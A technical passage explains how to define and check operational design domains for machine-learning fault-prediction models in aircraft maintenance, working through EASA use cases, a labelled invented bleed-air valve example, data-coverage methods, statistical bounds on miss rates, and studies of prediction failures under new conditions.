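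The ODD should also cover the sensors and the recording chain. El Mir and colleagues trace the data on an Airbus A320 from the sensors through a digital data bus to a central data management unit, and note that the receiving equipment depends on the operator's preferences, so two airlines with identical aircraft can produce different records. The ODD should list the sensor type, the software versions of the sensor and recorder, the sampling rate, and the amount and pattern of missing data the constituent can tolerate. The pattern matters because 20 missing seconds spread over a climb are easier to fill than 20 seconds lost just as the valve opens.

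Flight phase determines which physical process the data show. A valve under steady demand in the climb behaves differently from one opening during engine start. Climate and dust on the route matter on the day of the flight, and their effects also accumulate. A valve that spent last year in the Gulf may still contain dust from there after the aircraft has moved to Norway.

Age and repair history are harder to obtain because different companies may hold the records of flights since new, flights since overhaul, and the number and type of repairs. El Mir and colleagues report that manufacturers, operators and maintenance shops are often unwilling to share data. They also describe a predictive system that starts with manufacturers' design and test data, which airline data later supplement or replace. A specification should identify which source supports each range, since a valve on a test rig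 doesn't age like one on an aircraft.

The last two entries limit what the output means. The team has to list the fault modes that the model covers, because an unlisted fault can look like good health. It also has to state the prediction horizon. If L is the number of flights needed to obtain a part and a hangar slot, h the horizon and W the number of flights between the first detectable sign and failure, then a useful warning requires

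L < h ≤ W.

A fault that develops in 20 flights cannot meet this condition if the planner needs 60. The team must then cover that fault another way or leave the existing task unchanged.

### EASA's two maintenance use cases

EASA's Concept Paper contains two maintenance use cases. Both apply only part of the guidance, and neither includes an ODD, but they list enough conditions to show how much a full specification would need to add.

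The first concerns corrosion. Airlines currently inspect for it at a fixed threshold and then at fixed intervals, which they occasionally adjust based on what inspectors find. EASA proposes a model that learns from other aircraft's histories and estimates the corrosion risk at individual locations on each aircraft. The CAMO could then inspect a heavily exposed area earlier and a lightly exposed one later. The output might be a weekly report or a warning when an area reaches a threshold.

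EASA's inputs are unusually concrete. They include where the aircraft has been and when, temperature, rainfall, de-icing agents, pollutants, repairs and earlier findings from the whole fleet. They also include cargo, with seafood as the example, presumably because salt water leaks from it. But EASA does not state the limits: which aircraft types or protective coatings the model covers, how severe the exposure may be, how far ahead the model predicts, or how much of an aircraft's history may be missing. The limit on missing history would matter to any airline that buys a ten-year-old aircraft with two years of incomplete records.

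Inspectors record corrosion only where they have looked, so a location that nobody has opened may be corroded even though it has no finding. An ODD for this model should also list the areas with inspection results and the type of inspection used.

The second use case is damage detection in thermographic images. An inspector heats a composite part and photographs it with an infrared camera in a colder room. Damage changes how the material stores and conducts heat, so problems such as water in a honeycomb panel become visible. The software marks suspicious areas and classifies the damage, and the inspector decides whether the part is sound, has allowable damage or needs further work.

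Here EASA comes closer to defining a domain by naming the type of structure, the material and the defect. It also strictly limits each configuration of the system to the appropriate structure, so a system trained to find delamination in carbon-fibre laminate would not be acceptable for bonded aluminium. EASA compares this restriction with the way human inspectors qualify for particular methods on particular structures. It notes that "operation" and "limitation" are not typical terms in maintenance, which may explain why the use case has no table of operating conditions.

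Most of the missing conditions concern how the picture is taken: camera resolution, distance and angle, the temperature difference, and the time since heating. Paint, panel thickness, earlier repairs and the smallest defect the system must find are also missing. The time since heating should have a strict limit because the contrast between damaged and sound material fades as the part cools.

EASA proposes to handle some of this through calibration. Inspectors already adjust their equipment on test pieces with artificial defects that the aircraft manufacturer has defined. For the new system, the end user would train the model on a data set from the manufacturer and then show that it classifies all the standard samples correctly. The analogy is helpful but incomplete, because adjusting an ultrasonic probe changes its sensitivity, whereas training creates the function itself. Two workshops could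 therefore end up with different models, which is hard to reconcile with guidance that covers models frozen at approval. A model could also classify every artificial defect correctly and still fail to recognise natural ones.

In EASA's air traffic use case on the spacing of landing aircraft, the developers use local expert knowledge and historical analysis to define a separate ODD for each input data set, including radar tracks, flight data and weather. A maintenance team could usefully do the same for sensor records, component histories and workshop reports, which tend to have different kinds of problems.

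### A worked example: the bleed-air valve

This example and its figures are invented. An airline has 60 twin-engine aircraft that each make six flights a day. Each engine supplies compressed air, called bleed air, for cabin pressure, air conditioning and anti-icing, and a regulating valve on each engine controls the air's pressure. Every 500 flights, or about 83 days, a mechanic connects a test set to each valve and checks that it regulates correctly. The airline wants to use a fault-prediction model to lengthen this interval to 1,500 flights, or 250 days. This would reduce the number of valve checks from about 526 to 175 a year.

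The check is safety-relevant because a crew that loses both bleed supplies loses cabin pressurisation and has to descend. To lengthen the interval, the airline needs maintenance credit, and it has to establish with its authority whether it can have credit for this task.

The team writes the intended use as follows. After each flight with usable data, the system gives the CAMO planner the probability that each valve would fail its functional check within the next 100 flights (h = 100). The system covers seal wear and gradual blockage of the pressure-sensing line, both of which take at least 300 flights to develop (W = 300). The planner needs 60 flights to arrange a part and a maintenance slot (L = 60). These values meet the condition above.

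The model does not cover ruptured diaphragms or loose clamps around the valve. A rupture develops within a few flights but immediately triggers a cockpit message. No task card mentions loose clamps, but mechanics notice them during the functional check, and lengthening the interval between checks would remove two out of three chances to notice them. The team therefore keeps a short visual inspection every 500 flights.

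| Parameter | Group | System's OD | Constituent's ODD | Expected distribution in the ODD | Data source and reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aircraft and engine standard | Operational | One aircraft type, engine standards A and B | Same as the OD | 70% A, 30% B | Fleet list; no narrower limit needed |
| 2. Valve part number and modification | Operational | Part V1, modifications 0, 1 and 2 | Part V1, modifications 1 and 2 | One third modification 1, two thirds modification 2 | Component records; too few faulty valves at modification 0 |
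| 3. Pressure sensor and recorder software | Operational | Sensor P2, software 5.0 to 5.2 | Sensor P2, software 5.1 or 5.2 | Half 5.1, half 5.2 | Configuration records; version 5.0 averages pressure over four seconds |
| 4. Sampling and missing data | System health | One reading a second, with any losses | One reading a second, at most 5% missing and no gap over 10 seconds | Under 1% missing on nine flights in ten | Flight recording; limit of the gap-filling code |
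| 5. Flight phase | Operational | Whole flight | Climb from 10,000 to 25,000 feet with wing anti-ice off | Usable climb on 85% of flights | Flight recording; steady demand on the valve |
| 6. Air temperature at departure | Environmental | −30 to +48 °C | −20 to +42 °C | At or below 35 °C on 97% of flights | Flight recording; too few faulty valves beyond these limits |
| 7. Departures in reported dust or sand during the valve's last 500 flights | Environmental | 0 to 150 | 0 to 40 | 0 to 5 for nine valves in ten | Airport weather reports and component records; too few faulty valves above 40 |
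| 8. Flights since new or overhaul | System health | 0 to 14,000, any number of overhauls | 0 to 9,000, at most one overhaul | Below 6,000 for 80% of valves | Component records; too few faulty valves beyond these limits |

The fleet has 120 valves, and six of them are at modification 0. The model must not be used to assess those six, so they keep the 500-flight check even though they are on the same aircraft as valves that qualify for the longer interval. Planning software that stores one interval per aircraft would assign the wrong interval to some valves.

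Rows 4 and 5 show where the constituent and the model differ. The constituent receives the whole flight, selects the climb and fills short gaps. The model receives only a complete climb, with roughly 450 readings from each signal. The five per cent limit allows the software to fill about 22 of those readings, and the separate 10-second limit prevents it from filling 22 in a row.

Two further conditions do not fit in the table. The historical data contain hardly any old valves on hot days, so with T as the temperature in row 6 and A as the flights in row 8, the ODD requires

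T ≤ 35 °C or A ≤ 6,000 flights.

About 3% of flights take place at temperatures above 35 °C, and up to 20% of valves have made more than 6,000 flights. If temperature and flight count are independent, this rule excludes at most 0.6% of the valve records that the other limits admit. The fleet produces 720 records a day, so the rule excludes at most about four a day on average, with more in summer.

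The other condition is that each valve must have at least one usable record in every 12 flights, which is two days of operation. The team accepts that any single flight may lack a usable climb, for example because the crew used anti-icing throughout. Without this rule, a valve could go unscored for a month even though every record that reached the model was inside the ODD.

### Errors to look for

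Copying a range from the training data is probably the easiest mistake to make, because software can produce the minimum and maximum in seconds. Suppose the hottest departure in the valve data was at 46 °C, but only three flights were above 42 °C and all of them had healthy valves. The copied range would include 46 °C, even though the data contain no evidence that the model can find a worn valve at that temperature. A copied range can also omit conditions the model will need to handle. If the data cover only the existing routes, the ODD will seem complete until the new route opens.

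An unstated configuration is harder to spot because no number looks wrong. In Kaakai and colleagues' take-off example, the limit of Mach 0.4 looks reasonable, but heavy cargo aircraft can exceed it. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft and should have said so, or they missed a requirement and should have set the limit higher, perhaps at Mach 0.5. The example also leaves out air temperature. Without it, a model given Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet can produce the response for Mach 0.225, even though both values are well inside the written domain.

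Werner and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared their 16-attribute ODD for horizontal collision avoidance with a six-attribute version from MLEAP, a Horizon Europe research project on approving machine-learning applications. The shorter version does not specify the aircraft type, so its data set could include helicopters. Likewise, omitting row 3 from the valve example would admit leased aircraft with recorder software 5.0, even though the software's four-second averages could smooth out the pressure oscillations that reveal a worn seal.

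Idealised values also deserve suspicion. Werner and colleagues explicitly assume no GPS error and, in line with earlier research, a pilot reaction time of zero, which no real pilot can achieve. If a maintenance specification required "no missing data", almost every flight would violate it, and planners would soon learn to ignore the warning.

Two planners may apply limits such as "normal operation" or "temperate routes" differently, and software cannot apply them at all. The team can replace nearly every such phrase in maintenance with a list of part numbers, a count of flights or a measured range. The team should also check that each value will be available when the model needs it. If the workshop reports an overhaul three months late, the age in row 8 will be wrong for those three months, even if the limit of 9,000 flights was carefully chosen.

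## Checking that the data cover the domain

Once the ODD is written, the team has to check whether the data cover it. For a fault-prediction model, each part of the domain needs examples of faults as well as healthy flights. An airline may record thousands of healthy flights a week but find only a few dozen faulty valves a year, so any gaps are most likely to be in the fault data.

### Sorting the records

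Kaakai and colleagues define six categories of data in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. The examples below use the invented bleed-air valve and the limits in its parameter table.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain, away from its boundary | A valve with 3,000 flights departs at 15 °C, with all other values mid-range |
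| Edge case | One parameter at its permitted extreme | The same valve departs at 42 °C |
| Corner case | Two or more parameters at their extremes | A valve with 9,000 flights departs at −20 °C |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | A valve departs at 46 °C |
| Inlier | Appears to be inside because of a data error | A valve with 9,400 flights appears to have 200, because a clerk entered a bench test as an overhaul |
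| Novelty | Inside the domain as written, but a missing parameter would have excluded it | A new workshop fits a different seal, and the ODD has no entry for the workshop |

Kaakai and colleagues count infeasible corner cases as outliers, such as a take-off from 15,000 feet, where no airport has a runway. In the valve's ODD, the equivalent is a departure at 42 °C with a valve that has already done 9,000 flights, which the rule on old valves and hot days excludes. Unlike the take-off, this combination will occur in service, so the software needs to keep such records from the model.

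EASA defines edge and corner cases by how rarely a value occurs, which suits maintenance better than defining them by whether a value is at a parameter's limit. A valve with no dusty departures is at the minimum for that parameter, so it is an edge case under the limit-based definition even though such valves may be the most common in the fleet. A departure at 38 °C is well inside the limits, but few flights depart in such heat, so a test plan should treat it as an edge case.

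A record's category also depends on which part of the system receives it. A climb record with a six-second gap is inside the constituent's domain, but it is an outlier for the model until the software fills the gap.

Kaakai and colleagues require developers to keep outliers, inliers and novelties out of the training data. They also want developers to analyse the outliers, because some may show that the domain is too narrow. A range check finds outliers but misses inliers and novelties. The team can find the valve with the false overhaul by comparing its flight count with the number of flights its aircraft have made since the valve was installed. To find the new seal, the team needs someone who knows what the workshop does.

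### What EASA requires of the data

Under objective DA-04, the applicant sets data quality requirements before collecting any data. These requirements cover the accuracy, resolution, origin and labelling of the data, whether the data still apply to the period of intended use, and how independent the training and test sets must be. The applicant then identifies sources and collects data according to the ODD (DM-01), and verifies the data against the requirements throughout the process (DM-07).

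Two of the requirements, completeness and representativeness, concern coverage. EASA leaves the applicant to specify how much of the ODD a data set must cover to be complete. A data set is representative if its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the inputs the model will receive in use.

These aims conflict. About 3% of the airline's flights depart above 35 °C, so a representative set of 1,000 flights contains about 30 of them, which is too few to study. A set with 200 flights from each of five temperature bands covers the heat properly but makes it seem far more common than it is. The team can use the second set if it measures the miss rate mᵢ in each band and weights it by wᵢ, the share of faults expected in that band:

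m = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₅m₅.

For single parameters such as temperature, EASA suggests standard tests of whether two distributions match, such as the chi-square and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. It advises applicants to set the requirements for a technique before choosing it, so that they don't justify a result afterwards. This advice matters with flight data because the samples are large. With 131,400 independent flights, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a difference of about 0.4 percentage points between two cumulative distributions, which is far too small to matter for a valve, so the team should decide in advance how large a difference would matter.

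### Dividing the domain into cells

A team can check completeness by dividing each parameter's range into bins and counting the records in each cell, which is one combination of bins. EASA gives this method as an example, in which the number of bins depends on how finely the team needs to resolve each parameter.

The number of cells grows very quickly. If the valve's eight parameters each had five bins, there would be

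5⁸ = 390,625 cells.

The airline's 60 aircraft each make 6 flights a day, or 131,400 flights a year in total. Even if every flight fell into a different cell, a year of flying would fill only about a third of the cells. Each flight produces a record for each of two valves, but the resulting 262,800 records are still too few to fill every cell.

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a way to reduce the number of parameter combinations that the data must cover. They first combine parameters that describe similar conditions. They then identify dependencies between the remaining parameters, remove combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety, and divide what is left into bins, with finer bins where a parameter affects safety more. A cell,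 meaning one combination of bins, counts as covered if it contains at least one data point, and they require every remaining cell to be covered.

They tried the method on a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five variables gave 55,296,000 cells. The team held the other aircraft's vertical speed constant and set aside the previous advisory, which left 192,000. Next came a limit from the physics of the encounter. If a near-collision means a height difference below 100 feet, and the aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, the largest height difference that matters with τ minutes left is

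h = 100 + 3,200τ feet,

up to the ODD's limit of 1,500 feet. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 cells, about 60% fewer.

The existing data contained 1.97 million rows but covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. After the reduction, they covered 2,001 of 76,416, or 2.62%. The percentage fell because Stefani and colleagues had removed most of the covered cells. The low figures are unsurprising because the team had not collected the data to demonstrate coverage, but they show that a large dataset can leave most of a domain uncovered. The method also lists the empty cells, which developers can use to create new simulated encounters.

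The largest reduction, 99.7%, came from choosing to leave two variables out of the count. That choice may suit the scenarios the team studied, but a reviewer should examine it more closely than the 60% reduction that followed from the physics and geometry. Stefani and colleagues also point out that a covered cell shows only that someone has tested the model there, and the model may have given the wrong answer.

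A maintenance team would have to adapt the method, which does not handle categories without a natural order, such as part numbers. For the valve, the team can simply list the permitted values. Engine standard, valve modification and recorder software have two each, and flight phase has one. With five bins for each of the other four parameters, the total falls to

2 × 2 × 2 × 1 × 5⁴ = 5,000 cells.

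If one temperature bin starts at 35 °C and one age bin starts at 6,000 flights, the rule on old valves and hot days removes another 200 cells. The year's records would then average about 55 per remaining cell, but they would be spread very unevenly.

Temperature and missing data vary from flight to flight, but the other parameters hardly change over a faulty valve's last 100 flights. Those other parameters form 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 200 combinations, and 30 faulty valves can cover only about 30 of them. The team should therefore count healthy records and faulty valves separately.

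The closest published precedent in maintenance is EASA and Collins Aerospace's work on a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings. According to Stefani and colleagues, the project team checked coverage only for combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, and judged it by looking at a plot.

### What MLEAP concluded

The MLEAP project tested a range of data-checking methods on tables, images and speech. One of its aviation cases was a maintenance task, detecting dents and lightning damage on aircraft in service. *MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, draws on more than 80 references and identifies over 15 factors that affect the completeness and representativeness of data.

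No method was enough by itself. Most of the tools had been built for another purpose, so they gave only indirect information about coverage. Experts had to analyze every result rigorously. The methods for speech data gave no helpful results. The project still rejected few methods outright and found the results encouraging overall.

Completeness is hard to measure objectively because doing so requires knowing the full extent and distribution of what the data should contain. For a valve, that would mean knowing every way it can wear. Galibert and colleagues also describe a necessary trade-off between representativeness and coverage, because developers must amplify rare cases for a model to learn them. But in the project's collision-avoidance case, two attempts to compensate for unbalanced data brought no clear improvement on unseen data.

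A CAMO needs more than a coverage percentage from a software tool. The supplier should also explain how it chose the bins, which cells are empty, and why an engineer considers each gap acceptable.

### Deriving the domain from the data

Four of the five DLR researchers who proposed this way of reducing and counting cells have also worked in the opposite direction, starting from recorded data and deriving the domain from them. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, surround each recorded point xᵢ with a smooth function αᵢ that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The functions combine into a single score for any condition x:

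α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x)).

If two recorded points each contribute 0.6, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The team uses held-back valid records to choose the threshold, so that only a set share of them, such as 10%, falls outside. The typical distance between neighbouring points determines the width of the functions. If the developers know that some conditions are outside the domain, the software narrows the nearby functions until those conditions score low enough.

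The team tested the method on two collision-avoidance systems whose domains were already known, using 622,110 recorded points for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. More than 99% of the conditions the method accepted were inside the known domain. With the 10% threshold, however, it accepted only 59% of the test conditions inside the vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the recordings contained no points from large parts of either domain.

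The method was much better than the simplest alternative, which draws the smallest convex shape around all the data. When the team removed a region from the vertical data, the convex shape accepted 54.7% of test points from that region. The new method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% once the team marked the region as outside the domain.

Christensen and colleagues' method was less reliable with sparse data in five dimensions. With the default widths and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the derived and true domains shared at most 2.9% of their combined area. A valve model with eight parameters and 30 faults is likely to be harder still. Christensen and colleagues warn that the method finds where data are dense, and that operation there may not be safe. They present it as a supplement to expert knowledge.

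In maintenance, a domain derived from every recorded flight would mostly describe where the airline flies, with almost no information about the conditions in which the model can recognise a worn seal. The method seems more useful for checking an ODD that experts have already written. Conditions that fall within the written limits but score low are probably gaps in the data, and recorded flights outside the limits may indicate a missing requirement.

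### Why failures are rare and what 30 can prove

Airlines remove many parts before they fail, so their data lack much of the failure evidence a model needs. A valve removed in working order after 6,000 flights shows only that it lasted that long. The data set should record that observation ended before the valve failed. Labelling the removal as a failure would train the model to raise alerts too soon, and labelling the valve as permanently healthy would hide any wear it already had.

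Once a fault-prediction model is in use, acting on its alerts removes some of the evidence needed to check it. If the planner removes a valve because of an alert, nobody sees whether it would have failed. The workshop has to strip the valve and report its condition, or the airline will gradually lose the ability to check the model.

In the invented example, mechanics carry out about 526 functional checks a year. These checks give the clearest evidence of a valve's condition, so the 262,800 valve records contain only about 526 well-established outcomes. Suppose the team trains the model entirely on another airline's data, 30 of the checks find a faulty valve, and the model detects all 30 faults.

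That does not show that the model misses nothing. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of detecting 30 independent faults in a row is (1 − m)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this probability falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

The model could therefore still miss up to 9.5% of faults. A single miss among the 30 would raise this bound to 14.9%. The team would need 59 faults without a miss to lower the bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

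The bound also applies only to the average over the whole domain. If 20 of the faulty valves are at modification 2 and 10 at modification 1, the separate bounds are 13.9% and 25.9%. Only 3% of flights depart above 35 °C, so if faults follow the same pattern, the team can expect about one of the 30 faults to occur in those conditions. One success in one attempt gives an upper bound of 95%, which is practically no evidence. If the airline also needed 20 of its 30 faulty valves for training, the remaining 10 would give a bound of 25.9% for the entire domain.

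Learning theory does not solve the problem. EASA asks applicants, under objective LM-04, for a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error in use. One formula it gives is

gap < √[(d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N],

where N is the number of training examples, d measures how flexible the type of model is, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With d = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and all 131,400 flights as independent examples, the gap could be as large as 21 percentage points. Galibert and colleagues obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks.

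### What simulation and test rigs can add

Engineers can run a valve on a test rig until it fails, which airlines would not deliberately do in service. They can fit a worn seal, block the pressure line by a measured amount and repeat the test at −20 and 42 °C. The rig also shows exactly when the damage began, whereas a functional check every 500 flights shows only that it began before the check. A simulation can vary conditions more cheaply than a rig, but it includes only the kinds of wear that its developers have modelled.

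A test rig does not reproduce a valve's full history of heat, vibration, dust and repairs, and it often has better sensors than an aircraft. A model trained on faulty valves from the rig and healthy valves from aircraft may learn to tell the rig from the aircraft. The team should also run healthy valves on the rig. If the model raises alerts for those, it is probably detecting the rig rather than a fault.

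EASA accepts synthetic data to fill gaps under DM-01. For the test set, it prefers real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. A supplier should report the results for real and synthetic data separately. If the model detects all of 30 real faults and 270 rig faults, the formula gives an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate, but 90% of those faults came from the rig. The bound for faults in service is still 9.5%. Repeated runs of the same valve also should not be counted as tests of different valves.

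Rig data are probably most valuable for training, because training on them leaves more of the scarce real faults for testing. They can also show that a fault looks the same at 40 °C as at 20 °C, which gives engineers a physical reason to accept a cell with few real faults.

### Splitting the data by aircraft

A developer who randomly assigns 80% of flights to the training set and the rest to the test set will usually get test results that are too good. Suppose a valve's seal wears out over 300 flights. About 240 of those flights go into the training set and 60 into the test set, so for nearly every test flight, the training set contains a flight with the same valve in almost the same condition, a few flights earlier or later. The model can score well by using that valve's slightly high pressure reading to identify it. This won't help in service, where the model must assess valves that weren't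 in its training data.

Such a split doesn't meet EASA's requirement, even though no flight appears in both sets. EASA defines independent data sets as having no common data and also a certain level of statistical independence, which consecutive flights of one valve don't have.

Counting flights as independent also overstates confidence in the result. Thirty faulty valves with 100 flights each provide 3,000 records. If the model classifies every record correctly and the developer treats the records as 3,000 separate faults, the upper bound on the miss rate appears to be 0.1%. The correct bound is 9.5%, because the sample contains only 30 faulty valves.

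The developer should put all flights from one aircraft in the same set. This also keeps its two valves together, because they share the same routes and weather. Valves sometimes move between aircraft, so the developer also needs to trace their serial numbers. If a valve has flown on two aircraft, the developer should put both aircraft in the same set or leave out the valve's records from one of them. Testing the model on data from a later period also helps to show whether it still works after changes in routes, software and workshop practice.

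A reviewer can check this quickly by asking for the aircraft registrations and valve serial numbers in each set and confirming that none appears in more than one.

### When to shrink the domain

If the data contain too few faults from part of the domain, the team can collect more data, test valves on a rig, or give a physical reason why evidence from neighbouring conditions applies. If none of these is practical, the team should use the number of faults in each region to narrow the ODD before running the final test.

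Narrowing a limit can be cheap. Suppose the ODD allows 40 dusty departures, but none of the 30 faulty valves had more than 25, and three valves in the fleet are between those values. If the team lowers the limit to 25, these three return to the 500-flight check. Each then needs about 4.4 checks a year instead of 1.5, so the airline does roughly nine more checks a year. A series of rig tests with dusty valves would almost certainly cost more.

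Lowering the temperature limit from 42 to 35 °C could put many valves outside the domain at the same time, and the airline might not have enough mechanics to check them all. Only 3% of flights depart at temperatures above 35 °C, but those flights are concentrated in a few weeks of summer, and the ODD requires a usable record from each valve at least once every 12 flights. With the lower limit, two hot days at a southern base could be enough to exclude every valve there.

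## How fault predictions fail outside the domain

Narrowing an ODD limits when an airline can use its model, so planners will ask how much harm it would do to keep using the predictions outside the ODD. That depends on whether the aircraft is flying in new conditions, its configuration or sensors have changed, or a part has developed a fault that was missing from the training data. Researchers have measured the effect of new conditions in experiments. For the other two changes, the best public evidence comes from investigations of helicopter accidents, although the monitoring systems on those helicopters used fixed formulas and thresholds instead of machine learning.

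### New operating conditions in simulated engines

Most experiments use NASA's simulated data on turbofan engines. The older collection, C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation), has one record per flight, with 21 sensor values and the settings for altitude, speed and throttle. Its subset FD001 contains 100 training engines and 100 test engines, all running at sea level with a deteriorating high-pressure compressor. FD004 contains 249 training engines and 248 test engines in six flight regimes, and its faults affect the fan as well as the compressor.

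Researchers usually report the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. NASA also has a score that penalises late predictions more than early ones. If d is the predicted remaining life minus the actual remaining life, in flights, each engine adds

e^(−d/13) − 1 if d < 0, or e^(d/10) − 1 if d ≥ 0.

An estimate that is 30 flights too long adds 19.1 to the score, and one that is 30 flights too short adds 9.1.

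Ürgen and Altınel (2026), in *Predictive Maintenance*, trained the same type of neural network on FD001 and FD004. The RMSE was 13.28 flights on FD001 and 15.71 on FD004, an increase of 18%. The NASA score rose from 320 to 1,534, partly because FD004 has more test engines, but the score per engine still almost doubled, from 3.2 to 6.2. RMSE alone can therefore understate the increase in the errors that matter most.

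This comparison shows that prediction is harder in varied conditions, but it does not test a network outside its domain, because each subset had its own network. Ürgen and Altınel's data preparation suggests what could happen in such a test. For FD001, they removed the three operating settings because these never changed, so that network has no direct information about altitude or speed. For FD004, they sorted the records into six regimes and scaled each sensor value by the average and spread within its regime, because a change of altitude could otherwise look like wear. The same software would assign a flight in a seventh regime to the nearest of the six and scale its sensor values incorrectly, and the network would still predict a remaining life as usual.

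NASA's newer dataset, N-CMAPSS, uses flight conditions recorded on real commercial aircraft and links each engine's wear to its operating history. The engines wear slowly until a fault begins, and then their health declines exponentially. In *Domain Adaptation via Alignment of Operation Profile for Remaining Useful Lifetime Prediction*, Nejjar, Geissmann and colleagues (2023) used 15 of these engines, all with the same type of fault. Five made flights of one to three hours, five made flights of three to five hours, and five made longer flights. They trained a network on one group and tested it on a group with longer flights, which reached altitudes and speeds that the training flights did not cover.

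| Trained on | Tested on | RMSE without adaptation | Lowest RMSE with adaptation | RMSE if trained on the tested group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flights | Long flights | 7.34 | 3.90 | 2.17 |
| Short flights | Medium flights | 4.59 | 3.71 | 3.16 |
| Medium flights | Long flights | 2.63 | 2.58 | 2.17 |

Without adaptation, the network trained on short flights had 3.4 times the error on long flights of a network trained on long flights.

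### What domain adaptation recovers

Domain adaptation uses sensor data from the new group of engines, without failure dates, to improve a model's predictions for that group. In the method that Nejjar and colleagues extended, one part of the network condenses the sensor data into features, and another predicts remaining life from them. A third part predicts from the features which group an engine belongs to. Training adjusts the first part to make the third less accurate, so the features gradually lose the information that distinguishes the two groups.

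Short and long flights contain different proportions of climb and cruise, so matching them as a whole can match the wrong phases. Nejjar and colleagues therefore matched climbing, level and descending flight separately. This recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost between short and long flights, and about 60% of that lost between short and medium flights. Little accuracy was lost between medium and long flights, and no method clearly helped there.

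These gains would be hard for an airline to reproduce on a new route. The adapted networks used sensor records from the new group that continued to the end of each engine's life. An airline that has just started long-haul flights will not have such records. The experiment also assumed that a separate system had already detected when the fault began.

Adaptation can also make predictions more dangerous. One simple method replaces some of the network's internal averages with those of the new group. On the transfer from short to long flights, it reduced the RMSE from 7.34 to 7.13 but worsened the average NASA score from 1.74 to 1.82 because it overestimated remaining life. On the other two transfers, it increased the RMSE as well. Suppliers of adapted models should therefore report overestimates of remaining life separately from the average error.

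### New operating conditions in real compressors

Experiments on real aircraft parts are rarer. In *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*, Zhang, Prakash and Tang (2026) studied compressors that supply air for the cabin and anti-icing. They first trained a model on two compressors that had lasted about 6,300 and 6,900 flight hours on the left side of one aircraft, then tested it on three others.

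| Tested compressor | Total life (hours) | Average error, original model (hours) | Average error, recalibrated model (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same aircraft, different position | 9,665 | 1,530 | 1,237 |
| Different aircraft, same type of position | 6,600 | 128 | 128 |
| Different aircraft and position | 11,300 | 1,952 | 761 |

The large errors came mainly from the way the model represented time. Its inputs included flight hours converted into waves, whose wavelength suited the lifespans of the training compressors. Late in the life of the 11,300-hour compressor, the waves reached values that had never occurred in training. When Zhang and colleagues removed the waves, the error fell from 1,952 to 1,730 hours, even though the waves had helped with compressors similar to those in training.

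The recalibration estimated each compressor's life from the early decline in its surge margin, a measure of how far the compressor is from unstable airflow. It extended that decline in a straight line to the level at which earlier compressors had been removed, then adjusted the model's wavelength to match the estimated life. This reduced the error for the longest-lived compressor to 1,149 hours. Changing to another type of model reduced it to 761 hours.

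Zhang and colleagues then tested the model on each of the 18 compressors in turn, training it each time on the other 17. Together, recalibration and the change of model cut the average error from 1,276 to 412 hours. Four compressors still had errors above 850 hours, and for two of them the recalibrated predictions were worse than the original ones. In three of the four, the early surge margin showed hardly any steady decline, so there was little basis for estimating a lifetime.

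In service, the errors could be larger. The model predicts the fraction of life remaining, and Zhang and colleagues converted it into hours using each compressor's actual total life, which nobody knows while the compressor is still on the aircraft. The records also end at planned removals, so "end of life" means the day of removal. In the first test, both badly predicted compressors lasted longer than those in the training data, so the test shows little about compressors that wear out early, for which overestimating the remaining life would be more dangerous.

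### Why simulated results are a poor guide to real ones

A simulated engine follows a pattern of wear that its developers chose, and the sensor readings usually show it clearly. In the simulated FD001 data, one pressure reading has a correlation of −0.78 with remaining life. In the compressor records, no sensor showed an obvious trend, and changes in flight conditions affected the surge margin about as much as thousands of hours of wear did. Zhang and colleagues also note that the lives of identical parts in a real fleet can differ by a factor of three or four, whereas simulated engines in the same conditions tend to wear at similar rates.

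N-CMAPSS has realistic flights, but its engine wear is simulated. The engines can develop only the seven types of fault that the dataset's developers included, and the data omit maintenance events such as a moved sensor or a wrongly entered serial number. If a model does badly when simulated conditions change, there is good reason to expect trouble in service, but even a good result does not show how large its errors will be on real aircraft.

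### New configurations and sensors

There is little public evidence of how learned models behave after a change of sensor or software. The closest comes from health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS), which record vibration on helicopters. *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011) describes several faults that the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found in the HUMS of the helicopter G-REDL while investigating its crash. These faults did not cause the crash.

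The main rotor gearbox on G-REDL reduced the engines' speed through two stages of planet gears, which travel around a central gear as they spin. Each stage originally had its own vibration sensor. In 2007 the manufacturer issued instructions to move the first-stage sensor to an accessory gearbox and use the second-stage sensor for both stages. The new software made this change for the gears but not for their bearings. The system therefore kept calculating the condition of the first-stage bearings from the sensor that was now on the accessory gearbox.

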